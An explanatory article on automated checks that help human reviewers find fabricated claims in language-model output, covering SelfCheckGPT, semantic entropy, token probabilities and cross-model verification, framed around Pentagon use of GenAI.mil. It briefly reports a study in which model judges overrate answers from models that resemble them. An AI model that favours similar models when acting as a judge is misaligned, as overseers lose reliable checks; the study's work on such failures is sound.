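# Automated consistency checks as aids to human reviewers of language model output

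## Why reviewers need help choosing what to check

Language models, such as ChatGPT and Gemini, are programs that write text by predicting which words are likely to come next. They can produce a false statement by the same process, and in the same style, as a true one. Automated consistency checks are programs that look for signs that a language model made something up. They score each statement by how doubtful it looks, so that a human reviewer with limited time can focus on the most doubtful-looking ones.

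Reviewers run short of time because drafting has become far faster than checking. In December 2025 the US Defense Department opened GenAI.mil, a portal that gives its staff access to commercial language models. By the end of August 2026 it had more than 1.7 million users out of a workforce of over 3 million, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Rolls Out Secure Commercial AI Capabilities on GenAI.Mil*. Much of the reported use is paperwork. Some users praise the portal for writing memos, slides and award packages, according to BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot You've Probably Never Heard Of*. Officials have also spoken openly about using AI to generate reports to Congress (Hale 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*). Such documents contain many names, dates, quantities and attributions, and someone is responsible for their accuracy.

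The errors are also hard to spot. In their survey *Large Language Models Hallucination*, Alansari and Luqman (2025) point out that older and simpler language models often produced obvious nonsense, while current ones make their mistakes in fluent prose that fits its context. A reviewer therefore cannot find the errors by skimming for bad sentences. She has to compare each statement with its source, which takes about as long for a correct statement as for a wrong one.

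### An invented example, and the measures it needs

In this invented example, a staff officer receives ten model-written summaries before a briefing, containing 400 claims in total. A claim is one checkable statement from a model's output. For example, "the northern bridge carries vehicles of up to 30 tonnes" is one claim, and a sentence that also gives the date of the last inspection contains two. Forty of the 400 are fabrications (usually called "hallucinations" in research papers), meaning claims that are false or that the source does not support. The officer has time to verify 60 claims, which would take five hours at five minutes each. Verifying all 400 would take more than 33 hours.

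The base rate is the share of all claims that are fabrications, here 40 out of 400, or 10%. At that rate, if the officer checks 60 claims at random without help, she should find about six fabrications and leave about 34 in the text. If she instead works down from the top of the pile, she gets through one and a half summaries and never opens the last eight.

Now suppose that an automatic check runs over the summaries first and places a flag, a mark of doubt, on 60 claims. It is a decent check but not an excellent one:

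| | Fabrications | Correct claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 24 | 36 | 60 |
| Not flagged | 16 | 324 | 340 |
| Total | 40 | 360 | 400 |

The true-positive rate, also called recall, is the share of fabrications that the check flags, 24 of 40, or 60%. The false-positive rate is the share of correct claims that it flags, 36 of 360, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged claims that are fabrications, 24 of 60, or 40%. If the officer picked claims at random, one in ten would be a fabrication, so checking the flagged claims instead lets her find four times as many fabrications in the same five hours. She still spends more than half of her time confirming correct claims, and 16 fabrications remain among the 340 claims she has no time to verify.

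Most checks give each claim a score, and someone then chooses the score above which a claim is flagged. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) evaluates the scores without a cut-off. It is the chance that the check scores a randomly chosen fabrication as more doubtful than a randomly chosen correct claim. The example has 40 × 360 = 14,400 pairs of one fabrication and one correct claim. If the fabrication has the more doubtful score in 11,520 of them, AUROC is 0.80. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ordering would give 1.0.

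A respectable AUROC does not guarantee useful flags, because precision also depends on the base rate. If the ten summaries contained only four fabrications, and the check kept the same true-positive and false-positive rates, it would flag about 40 correct claims and two or three fabrications. Its AUROC would not change, but its precision would fall to roughly 6%.

Accuracy is an even worse guide. A program that flagged nothing would be right about 360 of the 400 claims, or 90%, while the check in the table is right about only 348, or 87%. Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2025) reviewed 64 studies of fact-checking with language models in *Hallucination to Truth* and found that accuracy, precision and recall are the usual measures. They caution that such measures can mislead when one label greatly outnumbers the other, as happens in staff summaries with a few errors among many correct claims.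 They also object that a yes-or-no label hides how wrong a claim is. In the table above, for example, an inspection date that is off by a day counts as much as a bridge that does not exist.

### Is the claim true, and does the source support it?

The definition of a fabrication combines two failures that can occur separately, falsehood and lack of support in the document a claim is supposed to come from. Alansari and Luqman follow earlier work in calling the first a problem of factuality and the second a problem of faithfulness, though they also count ignored instructions and faulty logic as faithfulness problems.

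A claim can be true and still lack support in the source text. Alansari and Luqman give the example of a model that correctly names the author of *Pride and Prejudice* and then adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797. The date may well be correct, but it does not appear in the reference text, so a reviewer who has only that text cannot confirm it. The same thing happens when a model writing a staff summary adds a unit's home garrison from its training data, though the report never mentioned it. The garrison may be right, but the summary now attributes it to a report that does not contain it.

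A summary can also match its source and still mislead readers because the source is wrong. Before the Iraq war, US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had mobile biological weapons facilities. A presidential commission found in 2005 that virtually all of the information came from a single source, codenamed "Curveball", who was a fabricator. A word-for-word copy of his reporting would have passed every comparison with its source. *Using REASON to Improve Intel Analysis* (2023), published by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, recalls the affair and adds that people discounted or ignored contrary evidence. No comparison with a single document could have caught that failure.

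Whether a sentence's truth matters more than its support in a source depends on what the sentence claims. "The embassy reports that the port is closed" needs support from the embassy's report. If the sentence is "The port is closed," a commander who plans to unload there mainly needs to know whether it is true. Reviewers should know whether a check tested support or truth, even when it raises no flag.

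### Three kinds of check

A self-consistency check samples the same model several times and treats disagreement among the answers as a sign of fabrication. It needs repeated access to the model but no source document.

A cross-model comparison treats disagreement between models as a sign of fabrication. It needs at least one other model, preferably one that does not make the same mistakes.

An entailment check tests whether a claim must be true if the source text is true. It requires both the source document and the right passage from it.

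Only the entailment check tests support directly. The other two measure agreement, which is indirect evidence of truth and works only to the extent that fabricated answers vary and correct ones repeat. That assumption often fails. Alansari and Luqman report that methods based on a model's uncertainty often miss wrong answers given with high confidence, and that self-consistency methods struggle with subtle factual errors. Methods that look up outside evidence depend heavily on the quality of that evidence. Alansari and Luqman conclude that no single approach performs well in all circumstances and recommend combining them.

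When used for triage, these checks leave the draft unchanged and rank its claims so that the reviewer can start with the ones that look worst. In the invented example, 36 of the 60 flagged claims are correct, so an officer who deleted every flagged claim would remove more good information than bad. The check also misses 16 fabrications, so the reviewer can settle a claim, flagged or not, only by making the comparison herself.

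The value of this arrangement depends partly on how many fabrications the signals find and how many false alarms they raise, which researchers have measured extensively. It also depends on whether the reviewed product ends up with fewer errors, which good signals do not guarantee. Suppose that the officer, reading the summaries in her usual way, would have noticed five of the 16 unflagged fabrications because a date or place name seemed odd. If the flags draw her attention to the other 24 and she no longer reads the rest carefully, those five reach the commander. She still catches more fabrications than she would have without the flags, but a weaker check might only have changed which ones she caught.

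### What is on record in defence and intelligence

REASON (Rapid Explanation, Analysis and Sourcing Online) is one of two IARPA programmes close to this subject. It is meant to help analysts strengthen draft reports as they write. IARPA's *REASON* page compares it to an automated grammar checker, but for evidence and reasoning. The software is meant to point analysts to evidence they have not considered, including evidence against their view, and show where their reasoning is strong or weak. IARPA planned to work on it for nearly four years. REASON is designed for drafts that analysts write themselves, not for detecting machine fabrications. Its planned evaluation is still relevant because an independent team is to test whether analysts who use the software produce better reports, which studies of detection alone do not measure. The programme page reports no results.

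IARPA's BENGAL programme (Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations) deals with language models directly. *Using BENGAL to Reveal Large Language Models' Stripes* (2023) announced two 12-month phases, the second conditional on success in the first, and likened the eventual technology to an anti-virus scan. IARPA's *BENGAL* page now describes a two-year effort beginning in 2026. Its three topics are detecting and mitigating hallucinations, the leakage of sensitive information, and the use of poisoned or unreliable sources. The research teams come from Carnegie Mellon, Columbia, IBM, the University of Pennsylvania and the University of Southern California, and Los Alamos National Laboratory is the testing partner. This programme's page, too, lists no published results.

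BENGAL's description of the hallucination topic calls for techniques that catch ungrounded, incorrect or misleading output while doing little harm to a model's ability to make correct or plausible inferences. The second requirement makes the task harder because intelligence reports are full of inferences. "The brigade is probably short of fuel" may rest on five reports, none of which contains that conclusion. A strict test of support would flag that sentence every time, and an analyst who had to defend every such judgement would soon ignore the flags.

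In December 2024, the Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) launched a generative AI toolkit for leaders of AI projects, announced in *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024). The toolkit turns a departmental memorandum on generative AI into assessments for each stage of a product's development. It adds 33 tools for the risks of generative AI to an earlier toolkit for responsible AI, and a prescreening guide helps users decide whether generative AI suits their need. The toolkit is not meant for a staff officer who has five hours to check ten summaries, although a project leader who followed it might decide to build a check for her.

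According to the Pentagon, GenAI.mil relies on a safeguard that acts before the reviewer sees the text. BGR reports that the department's press release praised the Gemini version of the portal for retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software fetches documents and the model composes its answer from them. Here the documents include cached Google search results. Retrieval may make fabrications less common, but it does not help a reviewer decide which of the remaining claims to check first. Some service members also worry that the search results could compromise the integrity of the data. This is the Curveball problem on a small scale, since an answer can match a web page that is wrong.

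On 31 August 2026 the department added ChatGPT and Grok to the portal alongside Gemini, as Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*. Officials said that each model has distinct strengths and that they wanted to avoid depending on one vendor. Staff could in principle check an answer better by putting the same question to several models and comparing the responses. For the new services, MeriTalk lists chat, files, projects, custom assistants, reasoning modes and reusable "playbooks", but no feature for checking individual claims. All three models are cleared for sensitive unclassified material, so classified reporting is outside the portal's scope.

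A sponsored post on Breaking Defense (2024) describes a verification step in software from Primer, a defence supplier, that ties a model's answers to data sources, and compares this step to fact-checking. The post is the supplier's own account of its product, so it carries the same weight as advertising.

None of these sources reports a trial in which military or intelligence reviewers checked model-written drafts with and without flags. Such a trial may exist, either published elsewhere or kept inside an agency. Most of the available measurements come from translation, fact-checking, document review and radiology, where reviewers have different training and missed errors have different consequences.

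## Asking the same model again

A self-consistency check sends the same request several more times to the model that wrote the draft and compares the new answers with the first. The more a claim changes between answers, the higher its score.

This can work because chance can affect what a language model writes. The model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the software draws one. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At zero the software picks the most probable token, and at higher settings less probable tokens come up more often.

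Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, illustrate the idea with two unfinished sentences. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model is likely to give "footballer" a high probability, because Messi appears so often in its training text. Asked ten times, it will answer "footballer" nearly every time. After "John Smith is a", many professions are about equally probable, so the model might answer "lawyer" once and "farmer" the next time. Any one of these answers would look as assured as "footballer", so a reader needs to see several to tell the two cases apart.

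Self-consistency checks therefore detect guessing. Their main weakness is that they miss consistent errors. If training has left a model with a strong preference for a wrong answer, the model will repeat that answer in every sample, and the check will score it as safe.

### SelfCheckGPT, step by step

Manakul and his co-authors designed SelfCheckGPT for models available only through a service such as ChatGPT, where users may see the text but not its probabilities. The model first writes its main answer at temperature 0, then writes N more answers to the same request at temperature 1. The software splits the main answer into sentences, compares each sentence with each of the N additional answers, and averages the results into a score between 0 (consistent) and 1 (inconsistent).

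The most accurate of their five methods of comparison, the prompt variant, puts a question to a language model: does this sample support this sentence, yes or no? A yes counts as 0, a no as 1, and any other reply as 0.5. The score of sentence i is the average:

S(i) = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x_N) / N

Suppose the staff officer's model wrote "The northern bridge carries vehicles of up to 30 tonnes" and then summarised the same report five more times. Two of the new summaries give 30 tonnes, one gives 20, one gives 40, and one does not mention a weight limit. The replies are yes, yes, no, no and no, so the score is (0 + 0 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 5 = 0.6. The last summary counts against the sentence even though it does not contradict it. A true but minor detail that most summaries leave out can therefore get a high score.

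A cheaper variant replaces the language model with a small classifier trained for natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one text entails another, contradicts it or does neither. The classifier produces a number for entailment, z_e, and one for contradiction, z_c. The software ignores the "neither" option and computes the probability of contradiction from the other two:

P = exp(z_c) / (exp(z_e) + exp(z_c))

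If z_e is 3 and z_c is 0, P is about 0.05. If two of the five bridge summaries get 0.05, two get 0.95, and the one that leaves out the limit gets 0.50, the average is 0.50. This is a little lower than before because that last summary now counts as half a contradiction.

To test the method, Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3, then a leading model, write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly biographies, and drew 20 further samples for each. Human annotators labelled all 1,908 sentences and judged 39.9% to be seriously inaccurate, 33.1% to contain smaller inaccuracies and 27.0% to be accurate. On the 201 sentences that two people labelled, agreement was only moderate across the three categories (a Cohen's kappa of 0.60, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) and higher when the choice was just accurate or inaccurate (0.75).

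The main measure was the area under the precision-recall curve (AUC-PR), which is roughly the average precision as the cut-off moves from strict to lenient. A random ordering has an AUC-PR equal to the base rate.

| Method of comparison | AUC-PR for inaccurate sentences (%) |
|---|---|
| Random ordering | 73.0 |
| Similarity of sentences (BERTScore) | 82.0 |
| Automatically generated quiz questions | 84.3 |
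| Rarest single word across the samples | 85.6 |
| Entailment classifier (NLI) | 92.5 |
| Yes-or-no question to a language model (prompt) | 93.4 |

The best score is very high, but 73% of the sentences were inaccurate, so even a program that flagged every sentence would have had a precision of 73%. A check with a true-positive rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 20% would have a precision of about 92% on these biographies, but about 31% on the officer's summaries, where one claim in ten is a fabrication.

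Scores are lower when errors are rarer. When Manakul and his co-authors excluded the wholly fabricated passages and looked only for seriously inaccurate sentences in the rest, random ordering scored 29.7% and the prompt variant 53.2%. Sawczyn, Binkowski and colleagues (*FactSelfCheck*, 2025) later ran SelfCheckGPT on a second dataset with more varied questions, where random ordering scored 21.7%, the prompt variant 46.9% and the entailment classifier 32.6%. The texts differed as well as the error rate, so the lower scores can't be attributed to rarer errors alone. They are still a better guide than 93.4% to what a reviewer of mostly correct text should expect.

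The prompt variant also takes a lot of computation. With 20 samples, the officer's ten summaries would require 200 more summaries, and her 400 claims would require 8,000 yes-or-no questions. Fewer samples may work almost as well. When Manakul and his co-authors averaged sentence scores into a score for each passage, the correlation with human ratings was 0.78 with 20 samples and 0.76 with four. Four samples would reduce the officer's totals to 40 summaries and 1,600 questions, which a machine can finish before she has read the first page.

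### Scoring single facts instead of sentences

A sentence can hold several claims, and a reviewer who sees a high score for the whole sentence can't tell which one to look up. Sawczyn and colleagues built FactSelfCheck to score each fact separately. A language model lists the people, places and things in the draft, lists the relations between them, and then breaks each sentence into triples such as (Robert Smith, member of, The Cure).

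One version of FactSelfCheck also extracts triples from the samples and scores each fact by the share of samples that lack it. If 12 of 20 samples contain the triple, its score is 1 − 12/20 = 0.4. Another version skips that extraction and asks a language model whether each sample's text supports the fact.

On the GPT-3 biographies, the second version reached an AUC-PR of 93.4% for single facts. SelfCheckGPT reached 86.2% when each fact took the average score of the sentences it appeared in, and random scores reached 65.8%. GPT-4o labeled these 5,488 facts true or false by comparing them with Wikipedia, so the labels are less reliable than human ones. FactSelfCheck had no clear advantage for whole sentences. It was slightly behind SelfCheckGPT on the biographies (92.5% against 93.6%), and its best version was slightly ahead on the second dataset (48.5% against 46.9%).

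Sawczyn and his co-authors also gave GPT-4o the flagged items and asked it to correct the biographies from memory. The share of factual sentences was 23% with no flags, 25% with a list of doubtful sentences and 31% with a list of doubtful facts. Flagging exact facts helped the model more than flagging sentences, and the same may be true for people, though this experiment had no human reviewers. The method needs several extra model calls for every passage. It can also fail to extract any facts from short sentences, which then get a neutral score of 0.5.

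### Semantic entropy

Comparing answers word by word would produce many false alarms, because a model can phrase the same answer in many ways. Semantic entropy instead measures how much sampled answers vary in meaning. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced it in 2023. In their 2024 *Nature* paper, *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen, Kuhn and Gal presented it as a way to detect fabrications.

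The software asks the model the same question N times and groups the answers by meaning. In the standard approach, two answers belong together if each entails the other. "The limit is 30 tonnes" and "Vehicles may weigh up to 30 tonnes" entail each other, so they go into the same group. "The port is closed because of mines" entails "The port is closed", but not the reverse, so they go into separate groups. Comparing ten answers takes up to 90 entailment tests, two for each of the 45 pairs.

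Each group's share of the answers is its probability p, and the score is

SE = −Σ p log p

with the sum running over the groups. Suppose that ten answers about the bridge split 6/3/1: six give 30 tonnes, three give 20 and one gives 40. With natural logarithms, the groups contribute 0.31, 0.36 and 0.23, and the semantic entropy is about 0.90. Ten different answers would give the maximum, log 10, or about 2.30. If all ten answers are the same, there is one group with p = 1, and since log 1 is 0, the semantic entropy is zero. It is zero whether the ten answers are all correct or all wrong.

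Semantic entropy gives one score for the question rather than a score for each answer. In the 6/3/1 split, it is 0.90 whether the draft contains the popular answer or the one that appeared once. A SelfCheckGPT-style score would be 0.4 for the popular answer and 0.9 for the rare one. Semantic entropy also suits short answers better than reports. To use it on a staff summary, the software must first turn each claim into a question, such as "What is the weight limit of the northern bridge?", and collect answers to that question.

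### Wrong answers that repeat

In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) at the bank BNY measured how often fabrications repeat on seven sets of test questions. The share of fabricated answers whose samples all fell into a single meaning group ranged from 39% on AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous general-knowledge questions, to 99% on a set of summaries of financial texts. These fabrications have a semantic entropy of zero, the same value that a perfectly reliable answer gets.

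This made detection worse. On GPT-5.4, the newest of the four models in the study, standard semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.62, where 0.5 is equivalent to random guessing. The table compares it with three alternatives that use the same sampled answers.

| Task (GPT-5.4) | Standard semantic entropy | Graded similarity | Token probabilities (TopK) | Trained combination (Stacked) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
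| Finance and law questions | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Ambiguous general questions | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Summaries of financial texts | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Questions that combine several facts | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Answers found in a given paragraph | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Five-part questions on long documents | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Amounts on handwritten cheques | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

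The financial summaries are the closest to staff work. Pawar and colleagues had a language model write fictional texts full of similar company names and nearly equal figures, so that a careless summary would mix them up. Repeated requests for a summary kept producing nearly the same one, which assigned one bank's revenue to another.

Part of that 99% may come from the way the study grouped answers. The software converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and grouped answers whose numbers were similar enough, instead of testing entailment in both directions. Two whole summaries that differ in a single figure could easily be grouped as having the same meaning. The table's graded-similarity column supports this explanation. Graded similarity uses the same numbers without forcing answers into groups, and it reached 0.75 on the financial summaries, where standard semantic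 entropy was at chance, so the samples must have differed in some useful way. The gain did not hold with GPT-4.1-mini, a smaller model, for which graded similarity scored only 0.47 on the same task.

Checking claims one at a time would probably reveal more disagreement than comparing whole summaries, but it still could not expose an error that the model repeats in every sample.

### What token probabilities add

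Ten answers can agree even when the model gave a different answer a substantial probability. Some model services report the probability of each token, and sometimes those of a few runners-up. Suppose every sample dates a treaty to 2021, but the model gave "2021" a probability of only 55% and "2022" 40%. The probabilities show that the choice was close, which a reviewer could not tell from the answers alone.

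Pawar and his co-authors built a score called TopK, which is the sum of two quantities and needs no labelled training examples. The first is the average entropy over the candidate tokens, which is high where several candidates had similar probabilities. The second is the variance, across the ten answers, of the average log-probability of the chosen tokens. GPT-5.4 returned only one candidate per token, which makes the first quantity zero, so the TopK figures in the table reflect only the second. With GPT-4.1-mini on the finance and law questions, using three candidates instead of one raised the AUROC of TopK from 0.62 to 0.72.

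Neither repeated sampling nor token probabilities will catch a fabrication that the model both repeats and writes confidently. When Pawar and his co-authors looked only at questions whose samples formed a single group, the median TopK score was higher for fabrications than for correct answers on six of the seven tasks. Yet between 21% and 56% of these fabrications, depending on the task, scored below the median correct answer. An uninformative score would put about half of them there, so on the worst task token probabilities were no better than chance.

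The team also trained classifiers on the two signals together. One, called Gated, uses semantic entropy when the answers form several groups and token probabilities when they form one. Another, Stacked, uses both signals for every question. Stacked led or tied for the lead in 11 of 26 pairings of a model with a task, and it came within 0.05 AUROC of the leader in 20. It needs answers of the same kind already marked right or wrong, and a staff section would have to produce these itself. The rankings are also uncertain, because each task had between 30 and 200 questions and the leading method's confidence interval overlapped that of at least one other method on every task.

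A reviewer is more interested in how many fabrications a check finds for a tolerable number of false alarms. The BNY team measured the true-positive rate at false-positive limits from 1% to 15%. In the officer's summaries, a 1% limit would allow about four false alarms among the 360 correct claims, and a 15% limit would allow 54. At the strictest limits, from 1% to 3%, TopK or one of the trained combinations found the most fabrications on the tasks where any method separated them clearly. Raising the limit from 5% to 15% found substantially more on the finance and law questions, the paragraph questions and the cheques. It found few more on the financial summaries and the long documents, so the officer's choice of cut-off depends on the check and on how much time she has to review extra false alarms.

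### Fabrications that follow another fabrication

Later claims in a draft depend on earlier ones. If a model invents a garrison for a unit, it may then invent a commander and an arrival date that fit the garrison. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, tested whether semantic entropy detects such follow-up errors as readily as the first. In long answers from four sizes of Qwen3, a family of openly available models, fabrications that directly followed another had 28% to 34% lower semantic entropy than the fabrication that began the run. For the largest model, the average fell from 0.26 to 0.17.

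There were also more follow-up errors (10,900) than first errors (2,858). Chakrabarti's explanation is that the model's uncertainty peaks when it generates an unsupported token. That token then becomes part of the text the model continues, and fluent continuations of a false premise can be highly probable. So when a flagged claim turns out to be false, the unflagged claims right after it are worth checking too.

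The evidence is early. The preprint has a single author, the semantic entropy test covered only models with up to 8 billion parameters (far smaller than the commercial ones), and another language model, Claude, labelled the claims using web searches. The comparison is also between two kinds of fabrication. If correct claims in the same stretch of text also have lower entropy, the check might still rank the fabrications above them as reliably as before. Chakrabarti studied answers written from memory and does not claim that the findings apply to summaries of a given source.

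The preprint predicts that SelfCheckGPT would have the same difficulty but does not test this. SelfCheckGPT might avoid it, because each new sample starts again from the original request and need not contain the first false claim or anything built on it.

### Rewording the question, and a word with two meanings

Rewording a question is another way to look for instability. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) reworded each question up to 30 times, without adding hints, and also varied the instructions and the temperature. They called a wrong answer a "semantic illusion" if some version of the question produced the correct answer, and a "confabulation" if no version did and none of the answers expressed doubt.

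In papers on semantic entropy, "confabulation" means nearly the opposite. Chakrabarti, for example, describes the method as grouping answers by meaning "to flag confabulations", which here are errors that vary from sample to sample. Kim and colleagues use the word for errors that no rewording fixes. Yarin Gal co-wrote both the *Nature* paper and Kim's, so the difference isn't simply between the vocabularies of rival groups. A buyer who reads that a product "detects confabulations" should ask which of these kinds of error it detects.

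A confabulation in Kim's sense differs slightly from a consistent error. A model that has no idea of the right answer may give a different wrong one every time, so resampling easily exposes the error even though the model is never right. This may be why confabulations were no harder to detect than semantic illusions in one of Kim's comparisons. When the instructions asked only for an answer, seven methods that rely on some measure of uncertainty missed 34% of confabulations and 36% of semantic illusions.

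When Kim and her co-authors added an instruction inviting the model to reply "I don't know" if it was uncertain, persistent errors without any expression of doubt fell from 36% of wrong answers to 4%, because the model now expressed doubt on most of those questions under at least one wording. The same seven methods missed half of the remaining errors. Inviting a model to express doubt is thus an easy precaution that removes many errors before any check runs, but the few that remain are harder than average to find. These figures are averages across methods whose miss rates varied by more than 30 percentage points, and they come from trivia-style questions put to two fairly small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B.

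### When disagreement is not an error

A question can have several correct answers. One AmbigQA question is how many members a criminal jury has, and the dataset lists 6, 7, 12 and 15 as correct because the number depends on the jurisdiction. A model that gives all four in turn has high semantic entropy but has made no mistake. Pawar and his co-authors point out that such ambiguity is not evidence of fabrication. The high score is still useful to the reviewer as a sign that the draft should specify a jurisdiction.

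Advice is even harder to check this way. Suppose a model in a military crisis simulation recommends negotiation in one run, a naval patrol in the next and a blockade in the third. An inconsistency score for these answers shows that the recommendation depends on chance, which gives a commander good reason not to rely on it. The score doesn't measure truth, because a recommendation is not a statement of fact. Perfectly consistent advice can still be bad, since a model could recommend a reckless strike in every run. Intelligence judgements fall somewhere between the jury example and this one. A judgement such as "The brigade will probably withdraw" may vary across samples because the evidence is evenly balanced, in which case the variation fairly reflects the evidence.

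Self-consistency checks work best for names, dates, places and quantities. When samples disagree about a judgement, the reviewer has reason to check how strong the evidence is, but should not take the disagreement as a sign that the model made something up.

### How many samples, and how random

Drawing more samples does not reliably improve detection. The BNY team tried between 3 and 20 samples and found that 10 gave the best average across six text tasks, though the best number differed from task to task. In the SelfCheckGPT results, by contrast, more samples always helped a little. More samples help when the model sometimes gives other answers that the first few samples missed, but not when it repeats the same error every time.

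Raising the temperature helped expose such errors on HotpotQA, the task that combines several facts. When the BNY team raised it from 0.5 to 1.2, the share of questions with a single meaning group fell from 89% to 79%, and the average AUROC of the Stacked classifiers rose from 0.63 to 0.71. On AmbigQA, the same change lowered AUROC from 0.70 to 0.46, which is worse than guessing. Added randomness can make a model vary its answers to questions it would otherwise get right, and the check then flags those too. Someone setting up a check for staff reports would therefore have to try several temperatures on old reports whose errors are known, rather than copy a setting from a published study.

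### Languages with little training data

Intelligence staff often work with foreign-language material, and models make more mistakes in languages that are scarce in their training text. In one example from *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues, 2026), a version of Llama with 70 billion parameters correctly named Mertzon as the capital of Irion County, Texas, when asked in English and in German. It answered Albemarle when asked in Hindi and Harbor Beach when asked in Bengali.

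One study covered four models and five languages: English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. It compared two sampling checks, semantic entropy and a simple word-counting version of SelfCheckGPT, with a classifier that uses a model's internal activity. The models' accuracy fell sharply in the languages with less training data. The AUROC of all three detectors usually fell much less, and in some cases it was higher than in English.

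The internal classifier did better than the two sampling checks, but staff who use a commercial model through a portal cannot use it because they have no access to the model's internals. Unlike the sampling checks, the classifier also needs training, and it did poorly when Datta and colleagues trained it only on English and then applied it to another language.

A check with the same AUROC in two languages can still miss more errors in one than in the other. Suppose a check finds 60% of fabrications in any language, and that 10% of claims are fabricated in summaries of English reports and 30% in summaries of Urdu reports. In 400 claims from each set of summaries, the check would miss 16 fabrications for the English reports and 48 for the Urdu reports.

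## Comparing the answers of different models

A second model's answer can reveal an error that the first model repeats every time. *SAC3* (Zhang, Li et al., 2023) gives the example of a model that is asked whether 3691 is prime and always wrongly answers no. In one answer, its reason is that 3691 is divisible by 7 and 13, and in another, that it is divisible by 7 and 19. A self-consistency check scores the answer as safe because the model always reaches the same conclusion. A different model answers that 3691 is prime, and the disagreement gives the reviewer a reason to check the answer.

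Pawar and colleagues found that such consistent errors are common. The more often a second model makes the same mistakes, the fewer of these errors it exposes.

### Both models answer the question

In SAC3, a language model rewords the question up to ten times, and the software discards any rewording that changes the meaning. The model being checked answers the rewordings, and a second model, called the verifier, answers both the original question and the rewordings. A language model then compares each of these questions and its answer with the original question and answer, and gives 0 if the two pairs mean the same and 1 if they don't. It compares the questions as well as the answers because "yes" to "Is 3691 prime?" means the same as "no" to "Does 3691 have factors other than 1 and itself?"

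The final score adds three averages:

Z = Z_Q + λ(Z_M + Z_QM)

Z_Q covers the first model's answers to the rewordings, Z_M the verifier's answers to the original question, and Z_QM the verifier's answers to the rewordings. The weight λ reflects how much the user trusts the verifier and is normally 1. Suppose the draft gives the northern bridge a limit of 30 tonnes and the first model repeats this for every rewording, so Z_Q is 0. The verifier answers "20 tonnes" to the original question and to three of four rewordings, so Z_M is 1 and Z_QM is 0.75. With λ at 1, the score is 0 + 1 + 0.75 = 1.75, out of a maximum of 3.

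Zhang and colleagues tested the method on GPT-3.5's answers to questions from HotpotQA and NQ-open, with two small open models as verifiers. HotpotQA's questions combine several facts, and NQ-open's come from real users.

| Check | AUROC, HotpotQA | AUROC, NQ-open |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, same question | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Same model, reworded questions | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Verifier Falcon (7 billion parameters) | 0.83 | 0.68 |
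| Verifier Guanaco (33 billion parameters) | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| Reworded questions and Guanaco together | 0.87 | 0.77 |

On HotpotQA, the larger verifier helped considerably. But on NQ-open, rewording the question for the same model worked as well as rewording it and adding a second model, so rewording alone can provide some of the benefit people expect from a second model.

A verifier also needs enough knowledge to recognize a false claim. In another test, answers attributed to GPT-3.5 falsely claimed that some US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college. Rewording exposed 97% of these claims, Guanaco 46%, plain resampling 30%, and Falcon 21%. Guanaco and Falcon missed many of the claims because they often declined to answer. To check the staff officer's summaries, the second model would need the same source reports as the first, because neither model's training would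 have included the bridge's weight limit.

With four rewordings, a full check of each claim requires four answers from the first model and eight from the verifier. Checking 400 claims therefore requires 4,800 answers, plus the comparisons. Using more than five rewordings improved detection little.

### The second model examines the claim

In the second design, the verifier sees the claim and tries to refute it. *LM vs LM* (Cohen et al., 2023) is an early example of such cross-examination. If the draft gives a limit of 30 tonnes, the verifier might generate questions for the first model about whether a 25-tonne truck can cross, and whether two 20-tonne trucks can cross together. Answers that don't fit the claim count against it. A simpler version skips the follow-up questions and prompts the verifier for a verdict.

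*PROVE* (2026) compared models' verdicts on their own answers with verdicts from a second model, using questions about medical images. AUROC was 0.82 when GPT-5.4 checked other models' answers and 0.73 when the models checked their own. Part of this gain probably came from giving weaker models a stronger checker, since GPT-5.4 reached 0.80 on its own answers while the other models reached only about 0.65 on theirs. A model checking itself with PROVE's procedure also did better than GPT-5.4 did as an outside checker with any of the rival procedures.

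A model used as a judge may overrate answers from models similar to it. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine models judge the answers of 39 others without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, and the effect remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model was ten percentage points more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions.

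### Disagreement within and between models

Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, combine resampling with cross-model comparison. Their software measures how similar two answers are in meaning and computes three numbers:

- Within-model disagreement (AU) = 1 − the average similarity among the first model's own answers
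- Total disagreement (TU) = 1 − the average similarity between its answers and other models' answers
- Between-model disagreement (EU) = TU − AU

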